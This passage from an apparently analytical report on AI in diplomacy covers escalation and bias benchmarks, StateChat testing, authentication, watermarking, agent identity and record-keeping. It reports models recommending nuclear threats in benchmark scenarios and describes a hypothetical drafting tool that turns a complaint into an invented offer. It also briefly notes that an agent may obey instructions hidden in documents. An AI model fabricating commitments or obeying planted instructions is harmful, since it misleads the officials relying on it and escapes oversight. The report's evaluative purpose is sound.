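In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They swapped country names in the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Qwen2 chose it almost 45% of the time, according to *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary from CSIS, the think tank where the benchmark's lead researchers work. Models often recommended less escalation and intervention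 to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

Developers have since replaced all seven models, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The scenarios were also narrow. In one, a state that has rejected a border treaty can only accept its neighbour's position or send troops to occupy the disputed area, although most diplomats would want a third option.

The group's next study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covered 151 scenarios and eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers put every question to every model five times with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses were threats.

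The answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A tester therefore learns very little from a single trial. If a model threatens nuclear force in 20% of its answers to a question, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it. That chance is 33% (0.8⁵) after five runs and about 1% after 20.

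Across all models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some answers for China cited its no-first-use policy. They also reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an added option. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. This is arguably the most diplomatic answer, but the original questions only let models choose between cooperating and not cooperating.

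Early results in this field can be misleading. Before the nuclear study appeared, CSIS reported that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. In the August paper, the rate was below 2% of responses for every model. CSIS described a comparison of seven models and the paper covers eight, so the model versions or scenarios may have changed. Either way, a ministry that had ruled out a supplier because of the first figure would have had to reconsider within months.

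Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tried using UN Security Council records as the right answer. They had four smaller models vote on 66 rejected draft resolutions as each of the five permanent members, and compared the results with the real votes. When voting as the United States, Britain and France, all four models were more supportive than those countries had been. The results for China and Russia varied by model.

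Across five tests, Choi and colleagues report that the models generally favoured the three Western members over China and Russia, although the differences in the headlines they wrote were small. The comparison with real votes is the most convincing part. For two other tests, the researchers had to build a reference ranking. A vote in favour added half a point and a vote against subtracted a full point, with adjustments for who had proposed the resolution. This ranking puts China first of the five on human rights and the United States last, so a model that places China lower counts as biased against China, which many governments would find absurd.

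Another test has a similar problem. Choi and colleagues falsely told the models that a resolution had failed because of a veto and asked who had cast it. Three of the four models named Russia most often, which the researchers count as bias. But Russia has used its veto many times in recent decades, while Britain and France last used theirs in 1989, so a well-informed person with no other information would also guess Russia.

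Leanings can also depend on language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. The 15 apparently include Qwen3 Max, which scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, so some of them may consistently hold a position that the benchmark marks as wrong. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers changed with the language of the question.

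In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. They concluded that the leanings arise at this stage. Post-training shifted six of the seven models towards their developers' countries or regions. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the researchers wrote to it in French.

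*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found much the same geographical pattern in English, Russian and Chinese, but a different pattern when the task changed. A ministry therefore can't rely on somebody else's benchmark to show a tool's leanings, and has to test the tool on its own tasks and in its own languages. It should test with the search function switched on, because *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that models' answers about disputed territories diverged more between languages when the models drew on state media aimed at foreign audiences.

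### Why a lean matters in a drafting tool

None of these tests looks much like writing a speaking note. Ministries say that people will keep making the decisions. Amy Ritualo, the State Department's AI chief, told FedScoop that AI agents might stress-test policies but would not make foreign-policy choices. However, a tool can still influence those decisions. CSIS warns that models used in advisory work can frame choices and shape which responses seem acceptable.

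Suppose a neighbour's coastguard detains a fishing boat and the minister's office asks the tool for three options. The tool suggests a formal protest, sanctions and a naval patrol, and describes each accurately. It doesn't suggest a phone call between the two coastguard chiefs, which is how the last such incident ended. Checking the draft against its sources won't reveal this omission, just as it won't reveal a cable that the search missed.

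A bias towards one country can be even harder to see. The draft might use "stated" for one government and "claimed" for the other, or call the same kind of voyage a "transit" when one country makes it and an "incursion" when the other does. Human drafters have biases too, but these differ from desk to desk and colleagues learn to recognise them. If every embassy uses the same model, the same bias can appear in thousands of texts. Pozniak and Sania add that shared suppliers could cause the same failures across several ministries and their allies.

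The choice of supplier is therefore partly a policy choice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) makes this point about military targeting. In 90 simulated crises, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These numbers don't carry over to drafting, which is a very different task, but they show how far models can differ when given the same job.

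A ministry can look for such a lean by swapping country names. Testers describe an invented incident between two countries, ask the tool for a speaking note 20 times, then swap the countries and ask 20 more times. Officers who can't see the country names then count the accusing verbs, threats and offers to talk in each note. A government may want to address an ally more gently than a rival, so a difference isn't automatically a fault, but the ministry should have chosen that difference itself.

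### How the State Department tested StateChat

Pozniak and Sania's screen of published papers would miss tests like the State Department's trial of StateChat. About 150 people tried an early version over several weeks, according to the compiled version of the department's playbook. They included AI and cybersecurity specialists, staff from governance offices and people who already used generative AI often.

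The department applied three layers of tests to major releases of the prototype. Functional tests covered heavy loads, security controls, accessibility and regressions. Performance tests covered accuracy in context, misinformation and reliability, among other things. In user acceptance tests, groups of prospective users checked whether the tool met their needs. Using several layers makes sense because a chatbot can be secure and reliable and still give bad answers.

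Independent evaluators also assessed StateChat against seven characteristics, including safety, explainability and validity, and tested it for ten categories of risk tailored to diplomatic AI. The compiled version doesn't name the ten categories or give any scores, so an outsider can't tell whether the evaluators checked StateChat for bias towards escalation or particular countries, or how often its answers were wrong.

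After these tests, the department expanded access from 150 to 8,000 users over five months. To end this trial phase, it wanted core functions that worked under load, no unresolved critical defects, consistently positive feedback, enough support staff and backing from the organisation. Of these criteria, positive feedback comes closest to measuring the quality of answers, but it is a weak measure. The trial users were volunteers, who were presumably keener than average. ExecutiveGov reports that in a later survey, 96% of regular users said they would recommend the tool. Users know whether they like a tool and may know whether it saves them time, but they can't report errors they didn't notice.

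### What a ministry can take from Amsterdam

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the City of Amsterdam built a benchmark for government work in Dutch. The city first asked staff what mattered, through an advisory board of nine experts, 18 interviews and a survey answered by 429 users of its chatbot. The board gave the highest priority to energy use and social bias, while the users cared most about quality and factual accuracy. A foreign ministry would probably find similar differences in priorities between its leadership, lawyers and desk officers, so it should ask all of them.

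The team then compared 31 models on six dimensions: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model was best on all six. GPT-5 had the highest score for factuality, 0.76, and the lowest for honesty, 0.14, which means it properly acknowledged its limits on 14% of 530 prompts, such as questions that rested on a false premise. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. The researchers had turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down as far as possible, which may have affected the results, and newer models have since come out.

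The distinction is still useful for a ministry. An official might ask what two ministers agreed at a March meeting that never took place. A model that answers most questions about both countries correctly could still invent an agreement, and a test with only answerable questions would not reveal this.

Amsterdam's benchmark does not cover political bias, safety or searches of internal documents. The city's board considered political bias less urgent, but a foreign ministry would have to make it a high priority. Document search also matters, since much of StateChat's value depends on it. The ministry can copy the city's procedure but needs its own tests.

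City staff said that raw scores would tempt them to pick whichever model scored highest, so the team converted the quality scores into five levels. Samson and colleagues admit that this oversimplifies. They recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist, then adding task-specific tests and expert judgement before the final choice.

### Do benchmarks flatten political judgement?

Some critics would object to testing foreign-policy tools this way at all, because a benchmark can oversimplify contested political judgement and detach people from the moral questions involved. Pozniak and Sania, who describe this objection, accept it for any ranking of models on diplomacy as a whole. They defend only tests of bounded tasks that people supervise.

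The objection is strong. The Taiwan benchmark and the human-rights ranking both produce exact numbers, but only after someone has settled a political dispute by choosing the reference answer. Even bounded tasks have some of this problem. In the fisheries agreement, a lawyer has to decide whether "shall endeavour to" counts as an obligation. A ministry might also come to prefer the tool that finds the most deadlines, because nobody has a way to score tact.

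But refusing to test a tool doesn't leave the judgement to a ministry's diplomats, because the tool still has leanings that came from its developer, and nobody in the ministry knows what they are.

A ministry also has an easier job than the researchers, because it doesn't need an answer that every government accepts. In an official letter about Taiwan, the right wording is the ministry's own, and testers can check whether the tool uses it in every language. Analysis needs a separate test, because there the tool should set out what each side claims. Experts can judge whether each government would recognise its own position. If the ministry tunes the tool to repeat the official line in analysis as well, the minister may never learn what the other government thinks.

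When experts disagree, testers can record the disagreement. Suppose five officers each write options for the detained fishing boat, and three include a sanction. A tool that includes a sanction in about half its answers is within the range of the ministry's own practice, but if it includes one every time, it is outside that range and someone should find out why.

Human comparisons of this kind are still scarce. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The nuclear benchmark had no human answers to compare with, and Jensen and colleagues want future studies to collect them. A ministry already employs the experts it would need for such a comparison. It should rerun its test questions whenever the model changes and keep them secret, because developers may train later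 models on published ones.

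## How can readers tell what a machine wrote and who answers for it?

People who receive a letter from a ministry or watch one of its videos do not see the ministry's internal testing and review. They may want to know whether the message really comes from the ministry, whether a machine helped make it, and which official is responsible for it.

Whether a text is genuine, whether a machine wrote it and who approved it are separate questions. An ambassador can sign a genuine note that StateChat drafted, and a forger can type a fake one without any AI. Even when a text is genuine and written entirely by people, nobody outside the ministry may know who approved it.

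### An impostor and a digital spokesperson

The State Department cable that described the Gmail campaign was mainly about a different impersonation. In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two. The department believed the impostor was using AI-generated voice and text to get information or access to accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that the warning went to all embassies and consulates.

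A display name doesn't show who a user is, because users can type whatever they like. Signal encrypts messages between accounts, but encryption doesn't show who is behind an account. AI presumably made the voice more convincing, but a talented mimic would have posed the same problem. Detecting that the voice was synthetic would not have been enough either, since a ministry may use a synthetic speaker for genuine messages.

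In May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated figure that reads out consular announcements. The ministry said that people would write and verify the statements and that AI would help only with the visual part, according to Panorama.am's *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024). Odessa Journal notes that the figure does not replace the ministry's human spokesperson.

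Each video carries a QR code that links to the text of the same statement on the ministry's website. Rubryka's *Solutions from Ukraine* (2024) explains that viewers should not consider a video genuine if it has no code or the code leads to another site. The code is part of the picture, so it usually survives compression and screenshots.

But a QR code is only a web address that a phone can read. Ihor Rozkladai, a Ukrainian media lawyer, warned in Rubryka that scammers might make fake videos with forged codes. They may not need to forge one, since they can copy the code from a genuine video onto a fake, and a viewer who scans it will land on the real website. The viewer will discover the fraud only by comparing the spoken words with the text there. That comparison works for public announcements, if people bother to make it, but a ministry can't post a confidential message to a foreign minister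 on its website.

The best simple check on a private message is to call the supposed sender on a number found independently. The FBI recommends this in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, a December 2025 warning about impostors who asked their targets about trade and security negotiations, or for a code that would expose the targets' contact lists. A foreign minister's office, for example, could ask the US embassy whether Rubio had left a voicemail. The warning also lists visual and audio flaws to check for, such as distorted hands, but acknowledges that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify".

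Ministries have to authenticate what they receive as well as what they send. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a US congressional committee on China, wrote to Secretary of State Rubio about both (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He asked whether the State Department was adopting content authentication and whether it had a procedure for judging videos and messages that appear to come from senior foreign officials.

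### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets the recipient check the message itself. The ministry creates two numbers called keys, keeps one secret as its private key and publishes the other. To sign a letter, its software puts the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. The software combines the letter's hash with the private key to produce the signature, which it attaches to the letter.

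The recipient's software calculates the hash of the letter it received. It then uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash. In RSA, a widely used system, the arithmetic looks like this with toy numbers. The public key is 3, the private key is 7, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33 (written "mod 33"). If the letter's hash is 4:

signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

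check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

The check returns 4, the letter's hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody changes "could look at" to "prepared to" on the way, the altered letter has a different hash, say 9, but the check still returns 4, so the recipient knows something is wrong. To sign the altered letter, the forger would need the private key. Anyone can work out the key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are far harder to factor.

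A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show that the text is true, that a person wrote it or that the minister has read it. If a thief copies the key, the thief's letters will pass the check until the ministry revokes the key. The recipient also has to know that the public key belongs to the ministry, since an impostor can publish a key under Rubio's name as easily as they can use his name as a display name. To confirm ownership, an organisation that the recipient already trusts checks who owns the key and signs a certificate saying so.

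### Content credentials, and how they get lost

Content credentials use signatures to attach a history to a file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose a ministry films its minister and an AI tool adds subtitles:

1. The camera and the editing software record assertions, such as the time of filming and the use of AI for the subtitles.
2. The software calculates a hash of each assertion and of the video.
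3. It lists the hashes in a claim and signs the claim. C2PA calls the signed package a manifest.
4. A time-stamp authority can add a signed time, which helps later viewers establish that the certificate was valid when the software signed.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the issuer of the certificate on a trust list. C2PA (2025) describes separate trust lists for signers and for time-stamp authorities.

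If somebody later deletes the mention of AI, the hash of that assertion changes and the check fails. But the credential is only as trustworthy as the software and people that made it. For example, a camera can produce a valid credential for footage of an actor who looks like the minister.

Files can also lose their credentials. According to the explainer site ImgKey, a file converter that doesn't recognise the credential strips it out, and one that preserves it may still break its link to the picture by changing the pixels. A social media platform that compresses uploads can do the same. C2PA therefore allows two kinds of link. A hard binding is a hash of the exact content, so any change breaks it. A soft binding is a watermark or a fingerprint of how the content looks or sounds, and according to ImgKey it survives moderate changes. A viewer's software can then use the soft binding to look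 up the original credential, if somebody has stored a copy.

Copied text is a bigger problem for a foreign ministry. If a journalist pastes two sentences from a signed PDF into an article, the credential isn't copied with them. A reader who doubts the quotation has to find the original, so the ministry should publish it somewhere easy to find, as Ukraine does.

A genuine video can lose its credential on the way to the viewer, so a missing credential doesn't prove that a video is fake. A forger can also strip out the ministry's credential and sign the altered video under another name, so even a video with a valid credential may not be official, and the viewer has to check who signed it. The signature may identify only the software or the organisation. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation sign as well, so a press officer could personally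 vouch for a video.

### Did a machine help to write it?

Most of a ministry's documents carry no such credentials, and the ministry itself may not know which of them AI helped to write. In November 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported the result of a freedom-of-information request to the UK Ministry of Defence. The result showed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates.

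A few weeks later, the *Telegraph* ran 260 policy documents that British ministries had published over four months through Pangram, a program that estimates from style whether AI wrote a text. According to a summary by the Russian site Infox.ru (2026), the newspaper found that AI had written or helped to write 7% of the material. The figure was 85% for one Ministry of Defence document and above 70% for some documents from the Foreign Office and the environment ministry. Because AI use isn't tracked centrally, the Ministry of Defence would have to ask whoever wrote the document in order to confirm or refute the 85%.

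A ministry that wants to know has three methods available: labels that officials add, marks that the tool adds, and detection afterwards.

An official who writes "drafted with AI assistance" on a brief usually knows how it was written, so an honest label is good evidence. But people forget to add one, and some will worry that it makes them look lazy. They may also disagree about whether asking for a better opening sentence counts as assistance. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence has had a stricter rule, under which staff need a deputy secretary's approval before they use AI-generated information in the ministry's work. This rule makes a senior official answerable for each use, but it could hardly work for a tool as widely used as StateChat.

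Marks inside the tool don't depend on anyone's memory. The simplest is a hidden field in the document that identifies the tool and the passages it wrote, but the field disappears when an officer pastes the text into an email. A statistical watermark is part of the wording itself, so it survives copying. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves before each token, and makes the tokens in one half, the "green" ones, slightly more likely. Somebody with the key can then count the green tokens. Ordinary text should contain about 50% of them. If a 200-token passage contains 130, the excess in standard deviations is:

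(130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

The odds of that happening by chance are well below 1 in 10,000. But a 20-token speaking point would have the same proportion, 13 green tokens, by chance about 13% of the time, so the method is weak on short texts. Translation or heavy editing can also erase the mark. Ministries have another reason for caution, because anyone who holds the key, including the supplier if it has a copy, can tell which of a ministry's published or leaked texts came from the tool.

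Detection software needs no cooperation from the writer, but it can flag human text and miss AI text. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI reported that its own recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it in 2023. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, which is worrying for a profession that works in second languages. Newer detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports error rates close to zero for the detector Pangram on medium and long passages.

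Even a low error rate can mislead when few texts involve AI. If AI wrote a share *p* of the documents, and the detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the human ones, then the proportion of flags that are correct is:

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of documents written by AI and 2% of those written by people. If AI wrote 10% of the documents, about 83% of the flags are correct. If AI wrote only 2%, the figure falls to 48%, so slightly more than half of the flagged documents were written by people. With the same 2% share, lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the figure to about 95%. A ministry that wants to use a detector should therefore measure its false alarm rate on documents the ministry's staff wrote before they had chatbots.

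According to Infox.ru, detectors are more likely to err when a person has reworked the text or when it combines human and machine writing, as many government drafts presumably do. One officer might spend a week on an analysis and ask StateChat to tidy the prose. Another might have the tool do the analysis and then retype it in their own words. A detector that works from style could flag the first brief and miss the second.

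A ministry may have to accept that it can't tell whether AI wrote the mail it receives. When asked how many of its incoming information requests came from AI, the National Archives in Britain said it couldn't tell, but it can still answer them. Similarly, a foreign ministry needs to know that a neighbouring country's protest note is genuine, but it can usually respond without knowing who or what drafted it.

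### The case against labelling everything

A rule that officials must label every AI-assisted text works less well as more people use AI. Most of the State Department's staff already use StateChat at least occasionally. If nine in ten documents carried the same line about AI assistance, readers would stop noticing it. Officials would also have an incentive to add the line to everything, since nobody gets into trouble for labelling too much.

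The same line would also appear on a brief in which AI corrected the commas and on one in which AI summarised forty cables that nobody opened. Readers might trust the first brief too little and an unlabelled brief too much, even though a tired colleague could have given its author a wrong date. In diplomacy, recipients can also read meaning into the label itself. A government that receives condolences marked "drafted with AI" may well take offence.

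Supporters of labels can reasonably argue that some texts need one, to warn readers where the usual assumptions don't hold. A minister normally assumes, for example, that whoever summarised the cables has read them. But the useful information is what people checked. A label such as "Machine translation; a linguist has checked paragraphs 4 to 6" shows the minister which paragraphs to be careful with, and it would remain useful even if every translation started with a machine.

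Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people, must be disclosed even if a person has reviewed them. This division seems sensible for a foreign ministry too. It could always label synthetic faces and voices, label texts that nobody has checked properly, and make an official responsible for the rest. It should also record AI use internally, where labels carry no risk of causing offence, so that it can answer the question the UK Ministry of Defence received.

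### Who answers for the text?

Other governments will hold a state to its diplomatic notes, whether a person or a machine drafted them. Within the ministry, specific people have to be responsible. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) assigns each use of AI an accountable owner, who oversees how the department manages it. The department assesses the risks before introducing a use and reviews them regularly. As of December 2025, its Chief Information Officer was responsible for compliance with government-wide AI policy.

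This addresses part of Green's complaint that blame falls on whoever approved the output while those who chose the tool escape it. If DFAT used AI to translate press reports, the owner of that use would have to explain why the tool was good enough for the job. But the owner would not have read each translation and couldn't sensibly answer for a wrong verb in one. The ministry therefore needs to name both the owner of the use and the official who approved each text.

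Britain's Ministry of Defence has senior people who answer for its AI systems, but no central list of the policy documents those systems helped to produce. Each of its major organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, according to the UK Defence Journal. If a system invented references, its senior officer would not know which documents to correct.

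Diplomats also move to a new post every few years, so an AI use assigned to a person rather than a position may lose its owner when that person leaves. DFAT's public statement doesn't explain how it handles this. A ministry could assign ownership to a position and require each successor to sign for it, as many embassies do with the keys to the safe.

### Agents need identities of their own

Because an agent acts in other systems, the ministry also has to know which software acted and on whose authority. Fletcher's modest example is a State Department agent that would "put in my leave slip, which is in a different system", according to Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*.

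If the agent logs in as the employee, which is the easy way to build this, the leave system records that the employee filed the slip, and nobody can later tell whether the employee or the agent did it. The agent can also open everything the employee can, including files unrelated to leave.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project on how to do better. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and want to adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act in another on a user's behalf. With OAuth, filing the leave slip might work like this:

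1. The ministry registers the agent under its own identity, so that other systems can distinguish it from a person.
2. When the employee asks for leave, an authorisation server issues a digitally signed token. It states that this agent, acting for this employee, may file one leave request within the next ten minutes.
3. The leave system checks the signature and the limits, accepts the request, and would refuse anything else, such as a change to the employee's salary details.
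4. The system records both the agent and the employee.

The ministry could make permission to send a cable valid only for the exact text approved. When the superior approves the text, the software puts a hash of it in the token, and the sending system compares that hash with the hash of the cable it receives. If the agent has changed "could look at" to "prepared to" after approval, the hashes differ and the system does not send the cable.

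Booth and colleagues raise two open questions, which are how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what the task will require, and how to judge the sensitivity of information that the agent combines. A minister's travel booking and an ambassador's calendar may each be harmless, but together they can reveal a secret meeting. Giving an agent its own identity also doesn't stop it from obeying instructions hidden in a document. It would carry them out under its own name with a valid token, so protection depends on limiting what the token allows.

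The NIST paper is a request for comments and sets no rules. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November 2026 talk by one of the paper's authors. The paper's proposed scope excludes chatbots that only search documents and answer questions, so it would not cover most of what StateChat does now.

Better standards for linking an agent's actions to a person also won't ensure that the person could have foreseen those actions. Suppose an officer authorises an agent to "deal with routine correspondence", and it accepts an invitation to a conference that the government is boycotting. The token correctly identifies the officer, who never saw the invitation and may not have considered it routine. The officer can fairly answer for the agent's messages only if the permission was narrow enough for the officer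 to foresee what the agent would send. For messages that commit the government, the officer probably needs to approve each one.

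## What should be logged, and how long should it be kept?

Suppose that a year after the embassy sent its cable about the tariff, the two governments open trade talks, and the other side denies it was ever "prepared to" lift the tariff. The officer who met the deputy trade minister has moved to another post, and the supplier has replaced the model twice. The archived cable shows only the final wording. To find out where "prepared to" came from, the ministry needs a log of what the tool received and returned, and of what people then did with the text.

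### A log entry for the tariff cable

A full entry, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Second secretary (political), staff number 20418 | Who can explain the meeting and the notes? |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 15:52:08 UTC | Did this happen before or after a known fault or update? |
| Tool and model version | Cable drafter 3.1; model version of 2 April; randomness setting 0.7 | Which other cables came from the same version? |
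| Hidden instructions | Set 31: "Use the house cable format. Prefer firm, active verbs. Mention earlier contacts." | Did the ministry's own instructions cause the error? |
| Prompt | "Turn these notes into a cable", with the notes: "Dep. min. says govt could look at lifting tariff" | What did the officer give the tool? |
| Documents retrieved | Cable 24-0387, paragraphs 4 and 5, with their text; search index of 13 May | Did the earlier offer come from a real cable? |
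| Output | The whole draft, including "is prepared to lift the tariff" and "made a similar offer in 2024" | Which words came from the tool? |
| Human edits | Officer shortened the title at 16:05 and left the rest | What did the officer change? |
| Approval | Deputy head of mission, 16:31; hash of the approved text | Who cleared the cable, and did the embassy send that exact text? |

Suppose paragraph 4 of the old cable reports that the deputy minister complained about the tariff but offered nothing. The ministry now knows that the officer's notes had the right words, and that the tool strengthened the verb and turned a complaint into an offer. The instruction to prefer firm verbs may have caused the first error. If the log had not recorded that instruction, the ministry might have blamed the model, bought another one and kept the instruction. The ministry can also search the log for every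 other cable that used set 31.

Technical logs often lack the last two fields. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. The paper proposes also recording where a person checked the work, how people corrected mistakes and who was responsible for the final decision. Its examples, an invented hiring process and a legal case about an airline's chatbot, don't show how well the scheme would work in daily use.

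Human edits are hard to capture because the officer may paste the draft into an email and rewrite it there, where the tool can't log the changes. One solution is for the cable system to store the log entry's number with each cable, so that software can compare the final text with the tool's output.

### Why the output itself has to be saved

It might seem enough to save the prompt and run it again when somebody has a question. But the model picks words partly at random, so a second run will almost certainly produce a different draft. If a cable has 300 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 90%, the chance of getting exactly the same text again is:

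0.9³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000000000002

Developers can remove the deliberate randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which one is chosen, and that can change the text that follows. A year later, the archive will also have grown, so the search may return different passages, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model.

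Running the prompt again can still help find a cause. If "prepared to" appears in 30 of 50 new drafts with instruction set 31 and in 5 of 50 without it, the instruction set is probably the cause. This test works only if the ministry still has access to the same model version, and it shows what the tool tends to write rather than what it wrote on 14 May.

### When does a log become an official record?

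A ministry can usually decide how long to keep a log. But text in a log can also be an official record, and the law sets how long official records must be kept, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

In August 2026 the US National Archives sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, whether AI material is a federal record depends on what people do with it, for example whether they rely on it in a decision, share it or use it for official business. Using an AI tool doesn't in itself create a record.

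| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Staff saved it in an agency system and shared it or used it officially | An employee kept it only for personal convenience |
| Output | Staff saved it in an agency system and used it for official business | Nobody acted on it |
| Meeting summary | Staff circulated it, or it serves as the official account | The user kept it as a memory aid |
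| Audit trail (a saved history of queries and results) | The agency captured it and used it, for instance in an investigation | It merely sits in the AI system |
| Software | The agency or its contractor wrote it or significantly modified it | It is a commercial product such as Gemini or ChatGPT |

By this test, the code that the State Department wrote for StateChat is probably a record, and the hidden instructions arguably are too. An unmodified commercial model underneath is not. In one example from the guidance, which is close to a diplomat's archive search, an agency may require its freedom-of-information staff to keep the prompts they used to search for documents, since they may later have to show how they searched.

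An agency can destroy non-records without the National Archives' approval, but it can destroy records only under a schedule the Archives has approved. Some of these schedules are very permissive. If staff need a record for less than 180 days, and not for legal or financial reasons, it is "transitory" and they may destroy it as soon as they no longer need it. If they used a record to make a later one, it is "intermediary" and they may destroy it once the later record exists.

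Under these rules the embassy has to keep the tariff cable. The notes, prompt and first draft are probably intermediary records or not records at all, so the embassy could lawfully delete them the same day. That makes some sense for drafts written by people, because somebody can still ask the author what they meant, but asking a model why it used a word a year ago won't reliably produce the real reason.

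The rule on audit trails has a similar weakness. A trail becomes a record when the agency captures it for an investigation, but an agency that deletes trails quickly may have nothing left to capture by the time anyone becomes suspicious. Some products also let individual users turn the trail on or off. The guidance lets each agency decide what it needs, so the State Department can keep more than the minimum. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that more than 3.4 million people across the US government were using AI in May 2026, so agencies' choices affect many people.

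StateChat's first prototype deleted data after 24 hours, so an investigator might have had only a day to examine it, although a separate security log may have survived. Fast deletion was a reasonable way to limit what a thief could steal from a small trial. It would be a poor rule for a tool that drafts cables, because a draft written on Monday afternoon could lose its history before a superior cleared it on Wednesday.

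The cable itself will last much longer. The US State Department's *AI For Declassification* (2024) describes cables as some of the department's most historically significant records. Classified records of permanent value become public after 25 years unless a review exempts them. A historian in 2051 may therefore read that a government was "prepared to" lift a tariff and have no way to learn that this was untrue.

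### What other archives ask for

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* uses a broader definition, under which all AI content that an agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record. Agencies may still destroy minor drafts and most prompts once they no longer need them. But if an output contributed significantly to an important or sensitive text, they should keep that output as a major draft, and may need to keep the prompt and inputs with it. An agency that can't keep the evidence it needs should consider whether AI is appropriate for that work.

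This rule fits diplomacy better than the American one because how much an agency keeps depends on the importance of the final text. An agency would keep more for a cable about another government's negotiating position than for a lunch invitation. The Australian archivists also warn that AI tools are generally poor record-keeping systems, so staff should move important material into the agency's archive.

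The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* goes further, requiring agencies to document all interactions with generative AI comprehensively, including prompts, responses and processing steps. The government's own chatbot, QChat, is only for records of short-term value, and it shows users a reminder of this. The New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI* changes the least, keeping the existing test of a record's function, purpose and value, whichever technology produced it.

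### A British minister's prompts

Under British freedom-of-information law, if staff use AI for work, the public can request both the prompts and the output that the authority holds. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, explains this in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. If a tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority has to search the tool. The authority can't withhold output just because the AI made mistakes, but it should explain its doubts about the output.

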